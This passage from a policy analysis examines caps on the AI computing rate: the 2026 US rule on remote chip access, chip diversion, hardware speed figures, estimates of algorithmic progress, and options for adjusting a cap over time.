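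The rule also applies after the chips are sold. A data centre that later starts providing more than the threshold to a restricted company needs a licence. Data centres already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that the rule does not make clear which existing arrangements qualify for this period. It adds that suppliers may now need to know who their customers' customers are, and that existing contracts may not allow them to ask.

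The main exemption is for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which videos to show. ChinaTalk reports that the exemption covers ranking, filtering and suggesting content, but not generating it. The same chips can do either, so the bureau would have to find out which they were doing. DayOne, which runs the two largest data centres in the Malaysian state of Johor, gets 69% of its revenue from a company with a leading short-video platform, probably ByteDance. The rule also does not currently cover Chinese companies that rent from data centres inside the United States, though ChinaTalk expects the bureau to clarify this.

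Lawyers question whether the bureau has the authority for this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau used to advise that providing computing power was a service outside its export rules, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. The bureau had also supported a bill to give it that authority, apparently because it thought it needed one. It now says that renting out chips in this way has been illegal since 2023, which Morrison Foerster calls contestable.

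ChinaTalk worries more that the Commerce Department will not use the rule, which the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote. Critics accuse Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick of stalling an earlier crackdown on diverted chips. ChinaTalk estimates that rented clusters provide a third of the computing power that Chinese companies can use to train their most advanced models, the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s, so much depends on enforcement. It also estimates that each additional tenth of China's rented computing power that the rule stops would delay China's frontier computing power by a little over a month by the end of 2028.

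In early November, before the rule came out, Oracle cancelled a reported lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent after American officials raised concerns. The officials did not need a meter to notice the lease, which would have provided roughly the capacity that Aguirre's cap allows if each chip was at least as fast as an H100.

### Old, diverted and scattered hardware

New controls would not affect the chips that companies already own unless engineers could retrofit them. Without retrofits, a regulator would have to find and count those chips. A site large enough to reach 10^20 FLOP/s would be hard to hide. It would need about 101,000 H100s, which draw up to 700 watts each, or about 70 megawatts in total before cooling. Ansari notes that infrared imaging can reveal undeclared data centres by their heat. At 10^17 FLOP/s, the chips would need only about 70 kilowatts, which many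 ordinary buildings could supply.

Chips can also disappear between the seller and the declared buyer. ChinaTalk reports that Megaspeed, a company under criminal investigation in the United States, bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. At Aguirre's figure of about $50,000 for a B200, that would buy 150,000 of them, and their combined speed on 16-bit numbers would be more than three times his cap. It is not publicly known how many of Megaspeed's chips went to forbidden users. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use. Officials could then compare the chips that arrived with those that a site declares.

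Open-weight models take away another means of control. Scher and Thiergart think it is difficult to monitor every copy of a deployed model, and their most promising approach is to keep its weights inside one secure data centre and monitor it closely. That approach fails once a developer publishes the weights. If each site had 16 H100s, reaching 10^20 FLOP/s would take about 6,300 sites, which would be a huge undertaking to run in secret. Reaching 10^17 FLOP/s would take seven sites, whose operators would only have to exchange text.

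## How would the cap keep up with faster chips and better algorithms?

As chips get faster, a fixed cap applies to operators with fewer and fewer chips. Reaching 10^17 FLOP/s takes about 101 H100s, but only two of the Rubin chips that Nvidia put into production in 2026, if the law uses the 4-bit speed in Nvidia's specifications. Better algorithms get more useful work out of the same number of operations, so the cap restrains each system less.

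A legislature would have to keep raising the cap as chips improved if it wanted to affect only the largest operators, but keep lowering it as algorithms improved if it wanted to hold constant what a system at the cap can do.

### How few machines reach the cap?

In 2025, Aguirre equated 10^18 FLOP/s with 1,000 H100s or 100 B200s. Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 has 72 Rubin chips in one rack. How many of these racks it takes to reach 10^20 FLOP/s depends on the number format used for the calculations.

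| Number format | Rated speed of one rack (FLOP/s) | Racks to reach 10^20 | Chips to reach 10^20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2.9 × 10^17 | 348 | 25,000 |
| 8-bit | 1.3 × 10^18 | 80 | 5,700 |
| 4-bit, dense | 2.5 × 10^18 | 40 | 2,900 |
| 4-bit, sparse | 3.6 × 10^18 | 28 | 2,000 |

The sparse figure assumes the chip can skip some multiplications by zero, so it includes operations the chip never performs. A cap on operations performed should use the dense figure. Real systems run below their rated speed, so they would need more racks than the table shows.

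The number of racks needed to reach the cap is falling quickly. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* gives 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP/s for the previous rack, so 70 of those would reach the cap. In 2025 Nvidia announced a rack for late 2027, built around a chip called Rubin Ultra. Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia's Rubin Ultra NVL576 rack expected to be 600kW* gives its 4-bit speed as 1.5 × 10^19 FLOP/s, so seven would reach the cap. Heise online's *Kyber Rack* reports that in 2026 Nvidia still planned to launch Rubin Ultra in the second half of 2027.

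Nvidia also sells groups of racks as one product. James's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* describes a set of 40 racks, some for storage and networking, with a combined speed of 6 × 10^19 FLOP/s. A customer who bought two of these sets could exceed the cap.

Much of this gain comes from using shorter numbers. Nvidia's design for a 100-megawatt data centre holds 40,000 Rubin chips, which perform 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers and 2 × 10^21 on 4-bit numbers with sparsity. Reaching the cap would take about 63 megawatts at 16 bits but only 5 at 4 bits. H100s reaching the cap at 16 bits would draw about 70 megawatts before cooling. If the law counts operations in every number format equally, the cap will apply to smaller sites much sooner than if it counted only 16-bit operations.

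Aguirre's lower thresholds are even more outdated. With 8-bit or 4-bit numbers, a single Vera Rubin rack exceeds the 10^18 FLOP/s at which he wants reporting to begin, and at the sparse rate three racks exceed the 10^19 FLOP/s limit of his safe harbour.

Cheaper chips let more people build a system at the cap, but they don't make that system less dangerous, so they are little reason to allow a bigger one. The case for raising the cap is administrative, since inspectors would have many more operators to watch as prices fell. Aguirre cites a study in which the cost of a given computing performance fell by about 30% a year, and warns that AI hardware could eventually overlap with consumer hardware. At his 2025 prices, 10,000 B200s cost about $500 million. If costs kept falling at that rate, the same computing speed would cost about $84 million after five years.

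### How fast do algorithms improve?

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less computation it takes each year to reach the same performance. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) defines algorithmic efficiency for both training and running a model, but its analysis covers only training. Most of the other evidence is also about training.

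The usual estimate of about 3 times a year comes from a 2024 study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the study found that the pre-training compute needed halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is 2.7 times a year, with a range of about 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar range of 2 to 6 times a year, which it also attributes to a 2024 study.

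*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a central estimate that better methods improve frontier models each year by as much as using about six times the computation would. The paper combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. It then compared models within three Llama families. The models in each family share a training recipe, so the differences between them show how much capability extra computation adds. Frontier models had improved by more than their extra computation could explain, and the paper attributed the remainder to better methods. The estimate is very uncertain. The first two families imply about 5 and 4 times a year and the third about 20, and the full range is 1 to 50.

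MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher estimate of 16 to 60 times a year. It covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training, which the 2024 study largely leaves out. It measures only how quickly the most efficient developers reduce the training needed to match an existing capability. That is the relevant rate if the worry is that a dangerous ability will spread to smaller operators, but it is less useful for predicting how fast anyone will reach an ability that no model yet has.

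Progress is also uneven. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the gains depend heavily on scale. Over a decade they might amount to only 20-fold for a model trained with 10^16 FLOP, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold. At the largest scale of 2023, 72% of the gains, measured logarithmically, come from the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, on which today's language models are based. A cap that fell by the same percentage every year would be too strict in most years and too loose after the next such change.

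### Do the estimates apply to inference?

The best evidence on inference comes from prices. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated what it cost to run whole benchmarks at the prices charged between April 2024 and November 2025. They counted all the tokens each model used, so a model with a low price per token did not look cheap if it reasoned at great length. For the most cost-efficient models, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, they looked at open-weight models, where competition keeps prices close to costs, and divided out the improvement in hardware. The price still fell by a factor of about 3 each year.

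Tadepalli uses their figure of 3.22 times a year (90% interval 1.54 to 6.75) for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. He concludes that the training and inference estimates agree, but notes that the inference figure is based on a few open models over a short period.

The agreement may be partly a coincidence, because prices can fall without any drop in the number of operations. If better software keeps a chip busy 40% of the time instead of 20%, the price of an answer can halve while the answer still takes the same number of FLOP. Switching to 4-bit numbers has a similar effect. Neither change would let an operator do more under a cap that counts each operation equally, so the price-based estimate could overstate how fast such a cap would weaken.

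Developers can also reduce inference computation by training more, without inventing anything. Tadepalli cites an estimate that 10 to 100 times as much training can reduce the computation needed for inference about tenfold, for example by training a small model for much longer than usual. Under Aguirre's cumulative cap, a developer whose model took 10^25 FLOP to train could use up to 10^27 FLOP to train its next one. By that estimate, the new model could do 10 to 100 times as much work at the same rate of computation. Reasoning models do the reverse, using more inference in place of some training, so an estimate of training efficiency would show an improvement even though each answer used more of the rate cap.

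A fixed cap may even become tighter for frontier models. Gundlach and colleagues find that the price of running these models on benchmarks rises by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because the models are larger and reason for longer. A system at the cap could then complete fewer tasks with each new frontier model, but more of the tasks that last year's models could already do. Whether the cap needs lowering therefore depends on the danger, because a fixed cap weakens against a known threat, such as an established level of hacking skill, but not necessarily against the first systems with some new ability.

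### How far would the cap have to fall?

Suppose the aim is to hold constant the amount of work of a given quality that a system at the cap can do. If algorithms become g times as efficient each year, the cap after t years should be

cap = 10^20 / g^t FLOP/s

Two years of progress at the different estimates would require the following caps, assuming that the training estimates apply to inference.

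| Yearly gain | What the estimate measures | Cap after two years (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Pre-training up to 2023; inference prices of open models | 1.1 × 10^19 |
| 6 times | Training for a given score on a combined capability scale | 2.8 × 10^18 |
| 16 times | Catching up with an existing capability, low estimate | 3.9 × 10^17 |
| 60 times | Catching up with an existing capability, high estimate | 2.8 × 10^16 |

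Faster hardware makes these reductions harder to enforce. If the cap were divided by 6 each year, it would fall in two years from the rated speed of 28 Vera Rubin racks (using the sparse figure) to less than that of one. If it were divided by 3 each year, it would fall to the speed of about three racks, which is less than that of one of the Rubin Ultra racks planned for 2027. A rule that at first applied to a few very large companies would soon apply to anyone who could afford a rack.

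A legislature could avoid this by leaving the cap at 10^20 FLOP/s, but after two years a system at the cap could do 9 times as much work at the lower of those two rates and 36 times as much at the higher.

### Earlier limits on operations per second

American export law has long restricted computers by speed, and officials struggled to keep the limits current. In the 1990s speed was measured in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 1998 required exporters to notify the government before sending computers faster than 2,000 MTOPS to certain countries, including China and Russia. Presidents Clinton and George W. Bush raised this threshold repeatedly. It reached 85,000 MTOPS in 2001 and 190,000 in 2002, which was 95 times the figure set little more than four years earlier.

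Changing the limit was slow because the act required the president to send Congress a report justifying each change and then wait 180 days, a period that Congress later cut to 60. The limit also applied to individual machines, so a buyer could get around it by linking several slower computers that were each legal to export.

In 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced its unit with Adjusted Peak Performance. This measure counts only operations on numbers of at least 64 bits and gives more weight to vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once. It suited the scientific supercomputers of the time, but it leaves out the operations on shorter numbers that give an AI chip most of its speed. A Rubin chip performs 3.3 × 10^13 operations per second on 64-bit numbers and 5 × 10^16 on 4-bit numbers, about 1,500 times as many. The bureau's rules for AI chips therefore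 use TPP, which also counts operations on shorter numbers.

The executive order of October 2023 required the Commerce Department to define which clusters companies must report and to update the definition regularly. The order's own threshold of 10^20 operations per second applied only until the department issued its definition. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that kept the same number but specified that speed be measured without sparsity. President Trump revoked the order before the rule became final.

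Every change to the export limit in this period was an increase, made in response to faster hardware. Computer makers wanted each increase, and officials could justify it by pointing to machines already widely on sale. Lowering an inference cap to offset better algorithms would be much harder politically, because companies would have to switch off equipment they had already bought and customers might lose a service they used.

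### Leaving the number to an agency

Aguirre would let an international agency adjust the limits. The agency would agree on the new limits with the countries that signed the treaty, and the limits would then be legally binding in those countries.

An agency can take account of new evidence, including a sudden breakthrough, but Aguirre does not specify what evidence should change the cap or how quickly the agency should act. If algorithms improve sixfold a year and negotiating a new cap takes a year, the cap will be six times too loose by the time the new figure takes effect. The cap could instead fall automatically unless the agency voted to keep it, so that companies that wanted a higher limit would no longer benefit from delay.

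Aguirre accepts that adjustment may eventually stop working. He expects compute caps to become harder to maintain over the next decade and thinks governments may have to replace them with rules based on risk or capability.

### A fixed schedule

A legislature could instead write the future limits into the law. One proposal for training, modelled on the 2°C climate target, would let the largest permitted run grow by about 58% (0.2 orders of magnitude) a year. The limit starts at 10^24 FLOP in 2022, so it would reach Aguirre's 10^27 in 2037.

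The same schedule would raise a rate cap of 10^20 FLOP/s to 10^21 in five years. The cap would rise faster than hardware costs fall by the figure Aguirre cites, so it would apply to fewer operators than if it stayed fixed. But if algorithms also improved threefold a year, a system at the cap could do about 2,400 times as much work after five years. To keep the amount of work constant, the cap would have to fall by about two-thirds each year.

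A published schedule lets companies know the future limits when they buy chips, and it gives lobbyists fewer occasions to press for changes. But a small error in the assumed rate compounds. Tadepalli's range for inference is 1.54 to 6.75 times a year, which over five years implies a total gain of between about 9-fold and 14,000-fold. That range is too wide for a legislature to responsibly fix five years of reductions in advance.

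### Starting low and restricting research

MIRI's draft treaty takes a third approach, setting the limits low and slowing the progress that would make them obsolete. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that nobody knows how much computation it takes to train a superintelligence, so the limit on training should be well below what today's frontier models used. Algorithms would improve during the one or two years the treaty would probably take to come into force. Its negotiators could change the thresholds later.

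The treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms. Inspectors would monitor training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, probably by checking them against a list of permitted methods that predate the treaty, and would flag any run that used a newer method. MIRI acknowledges that this is a gamble, because the older methods might already be enough to build a superintelligence within the limits.

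Setting the cap low would not, on its own, provide a safety margin for long. Suppose a legislature set a rate cap 100 times lower than the level it considered dangerous. Algorithmic progress would use up that margin in about four years if algorithms became 3 times as efficient each year, in two and a half years at 6 times, and in little more than one year at 60 times. Restricting research could make the margin last much longer, since many improvements in inference arrive with newly trained models. But inspectors would also have to stop new methods of running old models, and those methods are harder to find than a large training run. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from data quality, which a list of permitted algorithms would not control.

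### Adjusting by measured capability

The most direct method would be for a regulator to measure each year how much computation a given level of performance takes, and lower the cap in proportion. It could run the best available models on a fixed set of tasks. If they needed a third of the previous year's operations to reach the same scores, the cap would fall to a third of its previous level.

MIRI objects to capability limits on training because nobody knows what a model can do until it exists, and by then it may be too late. The objection is weaker for a cap on deployed systems, since a regulator can test a finished model before a company runs many copies of it. The objection still applies to inference inside the company, including the attempts at tasks that a model generates during reinforcement learning.

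The regulator would need to keep its basket of benchmarks useful, because benchmarks often become too easy within months and then cannot measure further progress. Ho and colleagues' method deals with this by linking old and new benchmarks on one scale, but it reduces capability to a single number. A model can be much better at programming than its overall score suggests, so a cap based on that score could be far too loose to limit hacking.

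Their method is also not reliable enough to trigger automatic changes. In simulations, it usually detected a doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months, but when progress had not accelerated, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. When they applied it to real models, it showed progress becoming 1.95 times as fast around April 2024, just below their twofold threshold. They recommend using such a signal to prompt further investigation.

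Companies would also have reason to distort the measurements. A company that found a way to get twice as much work from each operation would want to keep the method out of the tests, because the regulator would otherwise halve the cap. The regulator would need to know how many operations each test used, and Gundlach and colleagues already complain that evaluators publish too little about the resources models use.
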